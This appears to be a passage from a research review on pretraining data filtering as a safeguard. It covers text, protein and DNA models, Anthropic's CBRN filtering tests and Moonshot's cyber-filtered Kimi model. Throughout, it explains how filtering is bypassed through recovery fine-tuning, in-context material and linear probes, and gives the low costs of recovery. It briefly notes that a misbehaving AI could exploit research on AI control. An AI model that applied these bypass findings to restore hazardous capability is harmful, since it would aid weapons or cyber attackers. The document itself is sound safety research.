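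Putting the missing material in the prompt restored the filtered models' performance much more effectively than fine-tuning did. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored close to chance. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, they scored nearly as well as the baseline. This was an easy test, because the abstract always contained the answer and the model did not have to search for it. It shows that a filtered model can understand a text on the filtered subject, but not that it could plan a project around one.

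Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstracts. But none of the defences worked when the researchers fine-tuned the model first and then gave it the abstract.

### O'Brien's change of view

After the paper came out in 2025, O'Brien wrote in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that filtering was a promising way to keep models from acquiring dangerous technical capabilities. He was encouraged that Anthropic had reached similar results in a parallel experiment. One reader replied that a capable enough model might rebuild the missing knowledge from general science.

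By autumn 2026 O'Brien had become much more critical, but for a different reason. He now thinks the paper was too optimistic about filtering and should have stressed that it is not enough for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune them on the missing material or put it in the prompt. He writes that aggressive filtering may work for a while but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

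The paper had reported both of these bypasses, but O'Brien now thinks they matter more than he did then. In a 2025 footnote, he and his colleagues argued that a model with a search tool would give an attacker little extra help, since the attacker could search directly. O'Brien now thinks he was judging by the chatbots of the time. A chatbot that has read a paper saves its user some reading, whereas an agent that can carry out long tasks may do much of the work that follows. He cites his own research, where AI agents that run his experiments around the clock help him a great deal even though he knows how to program.

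Even if a filter caught everything and the model could infer none of what was removed, a more capable model could do more with the same few papers once someone supplied them. The filter would still keep the knowledge out of the weights, but that would protect less.

O'Brien's evidence is his own experience with programming, where an agent can do the whole job on a computer. Work on a biological weapon also requires a laboratory and practical skill, so an agent may help less with it. His argument also assumes that the attacker can find the missing material, which is harder for closely held knowledge than for published papers. The argument is strongest for open-weight models and for dangerous knowledge that is already public. For these, O'Brien wants developers to invest in methods that stop a model from learning a dangerous subject after release or reasoning about it in context. He thinks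 this requires new science, not just more of the known techniques.

One reader replied that they used to be more pessimistic about filtering and are now "more bullish". The reader gave no argument, but one can be drawn from a question quoted in the same exchange. At a parliamentary hearing in October 2026, the British MP Sarah Edwards asked why developers need to train models on everything if the public sector will use them for specific tasks. The developer of a specialized model could remove whole fields around a dangerous subject without making the model much worse at its task, and the model would then understand less of any paper that a user supplied. This would partly answer O'Brien's objection, but not for the general-purpose open-weight models that worry him most, because their users expect them to know biology.

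## Protein models trained without viral sequences

Developers filter the training data of some biological models too. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid in its chain, and a protein language model learns from millions of these strings. One common training method hides some of the letters and adjusts the model to predict them from the rest. The model learns which combinations of amino acids occur in nature, and researchers can use it to predict a protein's shape or the effect of a mutation. Such predictions about viral proteins could help someone design a more dangerous virus, and developers usually release the weights. Some therefore leave viral sequences out of the training data, as the developers of ESM3-open did. *Protein Set Transformer*, by contrast, presents a model trained on viruses and argues that it poses little risk, partly because only 0.2%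 of those viruses infect humans.

### Five model sizes and four filters

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. The models use the architecture of ESM-2, a widely used protein model from Meta. The researchers trained each model on about 315 billion tokens, one per amino acid, from a public database of some 50 million proteins. They built four filters, or tiers, and each wider filter removes everything the narrower ones remove, plus more.

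| Filter | What it removes | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 3 | Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 0.11% |
| Tier 2 | Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and others) | 0.26% |
| Tier 1 | All viral proteins | 0.88% |
| Tier 0 | All viral proteins, and similar proteins not labelled as viral | 4.8% |

At 3 billion parameters, they trained only an unfiltered baseline and models with the two widest filters.

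Maiwald and colleagues could look up which organism each protein came from, so they didn't need a classifier. Apart from errors in the database, their filters missed nothing. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether a model can work out the missing knowledge from permitted data, though it doesn't test what happens when some documents get past the filter.

### The gap at each size

The researchers measured loss on 5,161 viral and 3,000 non-viral proteins kept out of training. They also tested how well the models predict the effects of mutations, using experiments in which laboratories had made many variants of a protein and measured how well each one worked. The model ranks the variants by the probability it assigns them, and its score is the correlation between its ranking and the laboratory's, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The table shows how filtering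 changed the results on viral proteins, with loss in nats (the unit based on natural logarithms).

| Parameters | Increase in loss, tier 1 | Further increase, tier 0 | Change in mutation score, tier 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.0005 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.0007 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 | −0.124 |

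The gap in loss grew with every increase in model size. At 3 billion parameters it was 0.173 nats, so the tier 1 model typically gave the correct amino acid a probability about 16% lower than the baseline did. The drop in mutation scores was statistically significant only in the two largest models. On a third test, predicting which distant parts of a protein's chain touch when it folds, scores fell by 1.6, 1.7 and 2.8 percentage points in the three largest models. Loss on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.008 nats of the baseline at every size.

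These results support the trend that Rathi and Radford found in text, and extend it from loss to a task that biologists care about.

The filtered models' viral mutation scores still improved with size. Between the smallest and largest models, the score rose by 0.196 for the baseline and by 0.071 for tier 1. The tier 1 models therefore gained about 36% as much as the baseline without training on any labelled viral proteins, though this estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). Some of the improvement probably comes from rules that apply to all proteins. In the two largest models, filtering harmed predictions of viral proteins' stability less than predictions of how well they function.

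The tier 0 results suggest that larger models also made more use of close relatives. When the filter removes the relatives as well, the total gap at 3 billion parameters is 0.26 nats (the sum of the two loss columns). Leaving them in the corpus closes a third of that gap, compared with 22% of the gap at 650 million parameters and 14% at 150 million. This is what one would expect if better models can infer more from permitted data. However, some of the relatives may be viral genes that ended up in the genomes of their hosts, in which case part of the effect is leakage. Inference from the relatives also never caught up with training on the viral proteins themselves, because the baseline gained even more from those proteins.

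The growing gap comes mainly from one family of viruses, the Retroviridae, which includes HIV and accounted for about 78% of the increase in viral loss in the largest tier 1 model. The baseline predicted retroviral proteins much better than those of any other family, so filtering had the most to remove there. On mutations, the score fell by 0.342 for retroviruses but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. ESM-2 models are weak on viral proteins compared with other protein models, which limits how much ability filtering could remove.

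Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, for 150,000 steps instead of the 500,000 used for the original ESM-2. The gap at 650 million parameters was still widening when training stopped, so longer training would probably have made it larger.

### How much data restores the missing ability

For recovery fine-tuning, the researchers trained the filtered models on the 434,907 viral proteins that tier 1 had removed. They counted a model as recovered when it matched the unfiltered baseline of its own size. They usually checked every 500 steps, so the results are ranges. The table covers tier 0 models on the group of viral proteins that took longest to recover, which came from bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and unclassified viruses. One exaFLOP is 10^18 arithmetic operations. The token figures follow from the formula Maiwald and colleagues used to count compute.

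| Parameters | Compute, in exaFLOPs | Tokens, in millions | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | under 0.04 | up to 131 | up to 0.04% |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | 262–393 | 0.08–0.12% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 918–1,049 | 0.29–0.33% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 786–1,311 | 0.25–0.42% |

The compute needed rose with each increase in model size, but much of that rise comes from larger models using more compute per token. The number of tokens needed clearly rose up to 650 million parameters. Beyond that, the ranges for loss overlap, so the loss results do not show whether the largest model needed more tokens. Mutation scores recovered sooner than loss, and the number of tokens they needed rose from 131–262 million at 650 million parameters to 262–393 million at 3 billion.

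The most expensive recovery cost only $47 to $79 in rented computing time. The recovery was also nearly complete, since the recovered and unfiltered 3-billion-parameter models scored within 0.001 of each other on viral mutations after the researchers trained both further on laboratory measurements. The main side effect was that loss on non-viral proteins rose slightly, by 0.011 to 0.026 nats at 650 million parameters.

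### Why larger protein models needed more

Larger models improved more in the same number of fine-tuning steps, but filtering had also left them further behind their baselines. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that this larger gap outweighed the faster learning. They had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens, since larger models are usually more sample-efficient. They present the result as contrary to the trend in text, where larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining.

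The larger gap cannot explain that contrast by itself, because Rathi and Radford's gap also grew with size. The contrast more likely comes from how the two groups set their training budgets. Rathi and Radford's largest model trained on about 30 times as much text as their smallest, while every protein model trained on the same 315 billion tokens. Suppose the largest model in each series needs ten times as many recovery tokens as the smallest. As a share of pretraining tokens, the requirement would fall by about two-thirds from the smallest text model to the largest, but rise tenfold across the protein models.

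Some difference may remain after allowing for this. In Glarou and Jaggi's text experiments, a ninefold increase in model size raised the amount of text needed for recovery by about 40% after token filtering, and not at all after document filtering. The protein models needed at least twice as many tokens when they grew about fourfold, from 150 million to 650 million parameters. But Rathi and Radford chose the best fine-tuning learning rate for each model, while Maiwald and colleagues used one rate for all sizes, which may have suited some sizes better than others.

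The explanation also fits poorly with differences between viruses at a single model size. At 650 million parameters, tier 1 filtering had opened a gap of 0.361 nats on proteins from human-infecting viruses that are not on official lists of dangerous pathogens, and a gap of 0.029 on those from bacteriophages and unclassified viruses. Yet the tier 0 model recovered on the first group within 500 steps and took at least 3,500 on the second. The larger gap closed faster, perhaps because most of the first group are retroviruses and resemble one another, whereas the second group mixes many unrelated viruses.

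Faster improvement per step also does not prove greater sample efficiency. A model further behind has more room to improve, and a larger model has to reach a higher baseline to count as recovered. Counting the tokens each filtered model needs to reach the same score would separate these effects.

### Learning one viral family from another

To see how much the results depended on retroviruses, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning without any retroviral proteins. Models of every size recovered on the other viruses with about as much fine-tuning as before, so a model does not need retroviruses to relearn other families. The experiment does not show whether a model could learn retroviruses from those other families, because the researchers mostly left retroviruses out of the scoring as well.

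The narrower filters, which removed some viral families and left others in, give better evidence on that question. At 650 million parameters, loss rose mainly for the removed families, so training on the remaining families did little to make up for the missing ones. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that their models needed data from a viral family to become good at predicting its proteins. They trained no 3-billion-parameter models with the narrower filters, so they could not check whether this still holds at that size.

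An attacker could also recover some of the lost capability by fine-tuning on permitted data, without any viral data. The researchers fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter tier 0 model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only. Its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. On a separate set of 16 viral experiments, the same training closed 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with this training, so filtering kept most of its benefit relative to an unfiltered model trained the same way, but lost much of its absolute benefit.

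### Evo 2

Evo 2 is an open-weight model of DNA, with versions of 7 billion and 40 billion parameters. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training it on sequences from all domains of life, including bacteriophages but excluding viruses that infect eukaryotes. The model predicted the excluded genomes poorly, and its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. But nobody has trained a version of Evo 2 that includes these viruses, so it is unclear how much better it would have done with them.

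Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, used a set of tests called BioRiskEval to measure how well the exclusion held in the 7-billion-parameter version. They fine-tuned the model on related viruses and tested it on ones they had left out. When the fine-tuning data included other species of the same genus, the model needed at most 50 steps, or less than an hour on one GPU, to predict the missing virus as well as it predicted harmless training data. When a whole genus was missing, the model improved by only about 20% in one family and not noticeably in the other. As in the protein results, close relatives can substitute for a missing virus, but distant ones mostly cannot.

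Fine-tuning on a broad set of human viruses raised the model's mutation score from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of an ESM-2 model trained with viruses. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) also found in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* that fine-tuning Evo 2 on viral genomes excluded from its pretraining data improved some of its hazardous capabilities.

Wei and colleagues got almost the same score, 0.159, without fine-tuning the model. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a mutation's effect from the model's internal activity, on a few thousand measured mutations. They take the score as a sign that Evo 2 had acquired relevant knowledge despite the exclusion. That may be partly true, but the probe learned from mutations in the same proteins it was tested on. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B, a text model not trained on DNA sequences, reached about two thirds of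 Evo 2's score. Much of the result therefore seems to come from the measurements used to train the probe. Wei and colleagues call the correlations modest and do not claim that the model poses a real-world threat.

Little evidence exists on whether the exclusion keeps working as models get larger. In *ViroBench* (2026), a benchmark for viral genomics, versions of Evo 2 with 1 billion, 7 billion and 40 billion parameters produced viral gene sequences that were about equally similar to real ones. A filter that kept working would produce this result, but we can't tell whether the exclusion caused it without unfiltered models of the same sizes.

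### What carries over to text models

The growing relative benefit of filtering probably carries over, since it appears in two very different kinds of data and under two different training methods. Filtering's weakness against anyone who has the weights and the data that was filtered out probably carries over too. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering a biological model slows or deters attackers but does not block them, and warns that language models can help people remove such safeguards. Attackers may therefore need less machine learning expertise than they did when these tests took place.

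The effort needed for recovery is harder to generalize to other hazardous knowledge. Viral sequences are mostly public and come in a standard format, so an attacker can easily assemble a good training set. O'Brien and colleagues expect that for other hazardous knowledge, the text may be harder to get than the computing power.

The near-perfect filters used on protein data do not work for text, because text has no equivalent of a database that lists the source organism of every protein. The protein results therefore cannot show whether documents that get past a text filter would eventually reverse the trend.

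The limited transfer between viral families is also weak evidence about text. A textbook states general principles that apply to cases it never mentions, and a language model can reason from them in several steps. A protein sequence does not describe other proteins, and the protein models in this study make their predictions without such reasoning. They also cannot consult a paper. Maiwald and colleagues note that some newer protein models look up related sequences as they work, and filtering may limit those models less.

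## Filtering at two developers: Anthropic and Moonshot

Two developers of large language models have described how filtering worked for them. Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, tested filtering on text about weapons and decided not to rely on it for chemical and biological weapons. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that releases its models' weights, removed cybersecurity material from the training data of a model it announced in October 2026. At both companies, filtering weakened the targeted ability but left much of it in place.

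### Anthropic's experiment

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested a filter for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models had the same number of documents. They measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions from WMDP, which includes WMDP-Bio.

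The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of these questions correctly and the filtered model 30.8%, each with a margin of error of 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues describe this drop of 2.9 points as a 33% reduction. Guessing scores 25%, so the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance, and the filtered model was 5.8 points above it:

relative reduction = (33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%.

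Subtracting chance is reasonable because a model that knew nothing would still score about 25%, but dividing by a number as small as 8.7 magnifies any error in the scores. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the reduction could be anywhere from about 28% to 39%. Chen and colleagues also tried several filtering thresholds, and the 33% comes from one of them. If they chose that threshold after seeing the results, the figure would slightly overstate the reduction.

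The same calculation on O'Brien and colleagues' scores for all WMDP-Bio questions gives reductions of 42% for their weak filter and 46% for their strong one. The two experiments therefore agree more closely than their drops of 2.9 points and 12 or 13 points suggest. The main difference is that O'Brien and colleagues' baseline scored much further above chance.

Anthropic's unfiltered model knew very little about the subject. It scored 33.7% on WMDP questions, while always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. Chen and colleagues give the model's size only as "medium". Because its baseline is so weak, the experiment, like those with the 6.9-billion-parameter models, is a poor guide to how leaks would affect a much stronger model.

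At the chosen threshold, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in the filtered model's performance on prose, code, mathematics, general exam questions or natural science. They watched natural science most closely because an aggressive CBRN filter is most likely to damage a model's knowledge of chemistry and biology.

### A good classifier that made a bad filter

Chen and colleagues compared six ways of detecting CBRN text, from matching a list of names to prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written description of what to flag. The prompted model did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, but was too expensive to run over a whole corpus. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94, and the researchers used it to scan the corpus. They also tried adding the prompted classifier as a second step, but this combination slightly raised the WMDP score instead of lowering it.

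The most likely reason is that the classifiers were tested on unrepresentative documents. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. The harmless ones were answers to exam questions in chemistry and biology, and the harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions. Web pages and scientific papers look different from these answers, and Chen and colleagues suspect that this mismatch explains the failure. They also suggest that harm may be too nuanced to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn the distinction from examples.

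A high F1 score on synthetic documents is therefore a poor guide to recall on the real corpus, even for the filter that worked. As in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, the filtered model's remaining 5.8 points could come from leaks, inference or eliminating wrong answers. Testing the same filter with a larger model could have helped to separate these explanations, but Chen and colleagues report no comparison across model sizes.

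Chen and colleagues propose selecting documents with influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributes to a given ability, instead of with a classifier that flags dangerous-looking text. A developer could look for the documents that most improve a model's answers to hazardous questions. In principle, this would also find harmless-looking text from which a model infers hazardous information. Removing that text could still deprive the model of useful scientific knowledge. Chen and colleagues left to future work whether fine-tuning or prompting could recover the filtered knowledge.

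### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A commenter in a later online discussion said that Anthropic had filtered some CBRN material out of the training data to keep the model below a safety threshold, but that the model did not end up conclusively below it.

Anthropic's published account confirms the second half of this claim but not the first. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes its training data filtering only as "including deduplication and classification". Classification could mean a CBRN filter or sorting pages by quality. Anthropic describes the data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a 2026 model, in similarly general terms.

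The threshold triggers a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use CBRN weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 reached the threshold but could not rule it out, so it applied the protections as a precaution.

Opus 4 beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, while two earlier Claude models, including Sonnet 3.7, each beat them on 18. Anthropic's threshold for concern was 27. But Opus 4 did much better than Sonnet 3.7 on long tasks with several steps. In one trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, or 2.53 times as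 much. The ratio for Sonnet 3.7 was 1.53. All the participants' plans contained critical failures. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable but judged that 2.53 was too close to that limit to rule out ASL-3.

Knowledge scores stayed flat while scores on long tasks rose, as one would expect if a filter had limited the model's knowledge while its general ability to plan and use tools improved. But this is weak evidence that a filter was responsible. Anthropic calls the knowledge test unreliable because people graded it by hand, and a difference of one question is negligible. The models also had search tools in the knowledge tests, so their scores did not depend only on knowledge stored in the weights. Without an unfiltered Opus 4 for comparison, nobody outside Anthropic can say what any filtering achieved.

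For Opus 4, Anthropic relied on safeguards that act when people use the model. The company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the central role to classifiers that read the model's inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information. The paper's table of deployment measures also lists monitoring after the fact and payments to people who report jailbreaks, but not pretraining filtering. Anthropic says that most of the danger comes from help with long processes over repeated interactions, and that the measures are not meant to stop someone from extracting a single, commonly available fact. Filtering removes facts, so it addresses the danger of extended help less directly.

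### Why Anthropic did not adopt filtering

In January 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, publicly explained why the company had looked into filtering information about chemical and biological weapons out of pretraining data and decided against it. He granted that filtering is appealing because jailbreaks and stolen weights would no longer matter if a model knew nothing about a dangerous subject.

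Wei wrote that narrow filtering, which removes only information directly related to these weapons, had "relatively small effects" on the models' abilities. Broader filtering had mixed results. He thought more research could have improved them, but that success would probably have required removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry. That would have made the models much less useful for science, and Anthropic was not convinced that the reduction in risk justified this. Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models increasingly look things up for themselves. Anthropic had tried to filter for this too, but he reported that it did not give enough assurance against misuse.

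One commenter asked what had changed since August, when Chen and colleagues had sounded much more positive. Possibly nothing had changed, because a fall from 33.7% to 30.8% is both a relatively small effect and a 33% reduction in the above-chance score. Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether a filter could reduce hazardous knowledge without harming other abilities, and theirs did. Wei was asking whether a filter could make a model safe enough to release. That depends on the absolute benefit, and two thirds of the above-chance score remained after filtering. But Wei gave no figures and did not say which experiments he meant, so the two accounts may describe different work.

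Anthropic preferred its real-time classifiers, which Wei considered a strong defence and easier to adapt to new threats and jailbreaks. They also have an advantage with more capable models, because a classifier that reads the model's answer can block dangerous information whether the model memorized it, inferred it or found it through a search. A filter only addresses memorization. Classifiers are also quicker to correct than filters, since Anthropic aims to strengthen them within days or weeks of discovering a jailbreak.

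Another commenter argued that if dangerous knowledge is available through web search, a developer needs monitoring or a well-behaved model anyway, and either one makes filtering unnecessary. The argument fails for open-weight or stolen models, which the developer cannot monitor.

Wei limited his conclusion to chemical and biological weapons. He would not rule out filtering for subjects with little legitimate use or for research on controlling AI systems, which a misbehaving model could exploit. Chen and colleagues had made a similar suggestion about papers that describe how an AI might deceive or sabotage its developers.

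### What Wei's account leaves open

O'Brien, speaking for himself, welcomed Wei's account but did not think it should change anyone's mind about filtering without more evidence. He asked how much dangerous ability and how much neighbouring knowledge each filter had removed, relative to an unfiltered baseline. He also asked whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or several stages of filtering, and whether it had tested the models with textbook-style questions or with long tasks designed by experts. Finally, he asked whether Anthropic had run these experiments at all or had extrapolated from simpler ones.

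Some of his questions were about how to limit the harmless knowledge that models lose through filtering. Anthropic could have fine-tuned its filtered models on additional safe text to restore that knowledge, or replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. O'Brien's own team had replaced flagged documents with extra general biology, and he reported that this prevented most of the loss. If Anthropic did neither, Wei may have overestimated how much filtering harms a model's knowledge of science.

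Chen and colleagues answer several of these questions, but only for their own experiment. They used a fine-tuned classifier, tested the models with multiple-choice questions, and found no significant loss in natural science. They replaced the filtered documents with others from the pool, but do not report choosing replacements from neighbouring subjects. Their results do not cover the broader filters that Wei described as having mixed results, which matter most for his claim that effective filtering would cause too great a loss in science.

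More experiments of this kind would be affordable. A commenter estimated that training a 6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000. O'Brien hoped to study how filtering scales in 2026 but was short of computing power, and he urged Anthropic to publish any such work it had done. By the autumn he had moved closer to Wei's view that a filter protects less once agents can find and use the missing material themselves.

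### Whether better generalization explains the small effects

Another commenter suggested that filtering makes less difference as models improve because they can infer the missing parts from what they know. A second called this plausible but saw no evidence for it, and thought Anthropic had more likely switched to a cheaper approach. This commenter noted that much of Wei's case consisted of predictions, such as that tool use would make filtering less effective and that broader filtering would remove too much science. A third objected that a good argument is a kind of evidence.

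The third commenter is right that an argument can count as evidence, but leaks or the elimination of wrong answers could explain the small effects just as well as inference could. Wei gave tool use as his reason for expecting filtering to get worse, and mentioned none of these three explanations.

Wei called the results of broader filters mixed, which counts slightly against the idea that models mainly inferred the missing knowledge from neighbouring biology and chemistry. If they had, removing more of that science should have had a clear effect. But Anthropic may not have removed enough of the science the models were reasoning from, which would be consistent with Wei's belief that success would require removing a very broad range of it. To settle the matter, Anthropic would have to apply one filter to a weaker and a stronger model, test both without search tools, and then repeat the comparison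 with the neighbouring science removed as well. No results from such a test are public.

### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot could not rely on real-time classifiers as Anthropic does, because it releases its models' weights. In October 2026 it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with around 3 trillion parameters, and said it would release the weights by 4 November. The Indian Express reported that Moonshot had removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the model's reinforcement-learning environments while keeping its general coding skills. These environments are software in which a model attempts tasks, and training adjusts its weights according to how well it does.

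Moonshot tested the model on an internal benchmark of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, and a similar version trained without these measures scored 90.5%. The filtered model therefore failed twice as often, but it still succeeded about 90% as often as the unfiltered one. Filtering made the model less capable at offensive cyber tasks than it would otherwise have been, but the model still outperformed its predecessor, Kimi K3. Nobody had independently verified the scores when Moonshot announced them.

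In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network with no active defenders, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

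Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It can meet that goal and still release a model more dangerous than any whose weights are already public, because the strongest closed models are far ahead of the open ones. K3 outperformed the most cyber-capable open-weight model of June 2026 in the institutes' tests, so a successor that beats K3 may well extend the open-weight frontier.

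### Why most of the ability survived

Moonshot may have filtered too late. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* places the removed text in "mid-training corpora" and doesn't mention the main pretraining corpus. Mid-training comes between the bulk of pretraining and post-training, and typically uses more specialized text. If Moonshot filtered only at that stage, K3.1 Pro would hardly be a test of pretraining filtering, because it had already learned from whatever the web contains about computer security. Rathi and Radford's models lost much of the slowdown when filtering started late, so a filter at this stage would probably do little.

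Inference from permitted skills is also a strong candidate, more so than for biological weapons. Finding a vulnerability requires the same skills in reading and debugging code that Moonshot chose to keep. The model can also inspect the software and see whether an attempt worked, so it depends less on remembered facts than it would when answering questions about a pathogen. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 substantially more reliable in long cyber tasks than earlier open-weight models. It reports that K3 interpreted feedback from its tools correctly and recovered from failed approaches. A filter for cyber text would not remove these general skills.

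K3's results suggest, however, that a model can be good at coding in general and still fail at the hardest offensive tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* claims frontier-level performance across coding and other work, second only to the strongest closed models. Yet on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks in which a model has to turn a known vulnerability into a working attack, K3 never reached the most severe outcome, full control of the target. The most capable models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on the outputs of other models, may explain the gap. Whatever the cause, the gap leaves room for filtering to matter on the hardest tasks even if it hardly affects easier ones.

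An average score of 81% could hide such an effect. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 80% of the tasks in Moonshot's benchmark are so easy that any strong coding model completes them. The unfiltered version's score of 90.5% would then mean that it completed a little over half of the remaining hard tasks, and the filtered version's 81.0% would mean that it completed one in twenty. Filtering would have removed nearly all of the ability that distinguishes a dangerous model from other strong coding models. The missed tasks could equally be spread across all levels of difficulty. Anthropic's experiment had the opposite problem, since its unfiltered model scored so close to chance that there was little ability to remove.

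The size of the benchmark also matters, because if it contained 100 tasks and each version attempted every task once, a difference of 9.5 points would be barely distinguishable from chance. Moonshot changed both the text and the reinforcement-learning environments, so its comparison cannot separate their effects. Reinforcement learning may have mattered more, since a model can learn a skill through practice without reading about it.

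Once the weights are available, outside testers can run K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench and compare it with K3, which scored 32%. They can also measure how much cyber ability the model regains when fine-tuned on cyber material. But a weak result on the hardest tasks would not by itself show that filtering worked, because K3 already failed at them. Only Moonshot has the version trained without the measures, so it would have to test that version on the same tasks for comparison or let someone else do so.

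## How many times a model must see a fact to learn it

The example of two models that needed 1,000 and 50 exposures to learn a dangerous fact used made-up numbers. Several groups have measured how real models learn facts from repeated exposure. Their results suggest that the number of exposures a model needs depends on how much other text it trains on. A fact's frequency, meaning how often it appears relative to the rest of the corpus, matters more than the total number of exposures. Larger models can learn facts at lower frequencies.

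### Counting exposures with invented facts

A model's exposures to a real fact are hard to count because the same fact appears on the web in many wordings. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) describe a way to trace a model's knowledge to its training documents. The researcher chooses questions that the model answers correctly, edits the documents that seem to contain the answers, and repeats that part of the training. They found that existing methods of matching documents to facts do not fully explain which questions a model can answer. A developer who searched a filtered corpus for statements of a fact that the filter missed would probably overlook some too.

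Researchers avoid this problem by inventing facts, such as birthdays for fictional people. Each birthday then appears in the corpus exactly as many times as the researchers put it there, and if they chose it at random, the model cannot infer it from anything else. These experiments can therefore test whether a better model could defeat a filter by learning from leaked documents, but not whether it could do so by inferring the missing facts.

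### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models only on biographies of invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and the wording changed each time that person appeared in training. Apart from the name, a biography contained about 48 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Allen-Zhu and Li used each model's loss on the names and details to calculate the minimum amount of information it must have stored.

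Models of 1 million to 500 million parameters stored up to about 2 bits per parameter with 1,000 exposures per person and about 1 bit with 100, so a tenfold cut in exposures only halved the amount stored. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter for similar models.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. A hundred thousand hazardous facts, each as long as one of these biographies, would take up less than 0.04% of that capacity. The model would therefore have enough room to store the hazardous facts that a filter misses.

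Competition from other text, however, might increase the number of times a model must see a fact to learn it. In another experiment, only an eighth of the training text described the people of interest. The rest was drawn from descriptions of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared once or not at all. With 100 exposures to each fact about the people of interest, the models stored about 20 times less about them than they had without the added text. Even with 1,000 exposures, they stored 1.3 times less than they had from 100 exposures without it. When the added text instead repeated facts about only 1,000 people, it did not reduce what the models stored about the people of interest.

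Most of the web is closer to the first kind of added text, since it is full of facts that appear only a few times, and this should make leaked documents harder to learn from. But when Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker at the start of every biography of interest, the twentyfold loss shrank to twofold. They compare the marker to a website's name at the top of its pages. Leaked documents from one recognizable source may therefore be easier to learn from than the same number scattered across the web.

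### Forgetting between exposures

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how models learned individual facts during training. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model family, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and resumed training on the original corpus with a few invented passages added, including one about the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, at intervals of about 400 million tokens. After each training step, they measured the probability that the model assigned to the correct ending of sentences about each passage.

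The probability the model assigned to the fact jumped after each exposure and then declined until the next one. A model learns a fact when these gains build up faster than they fade.

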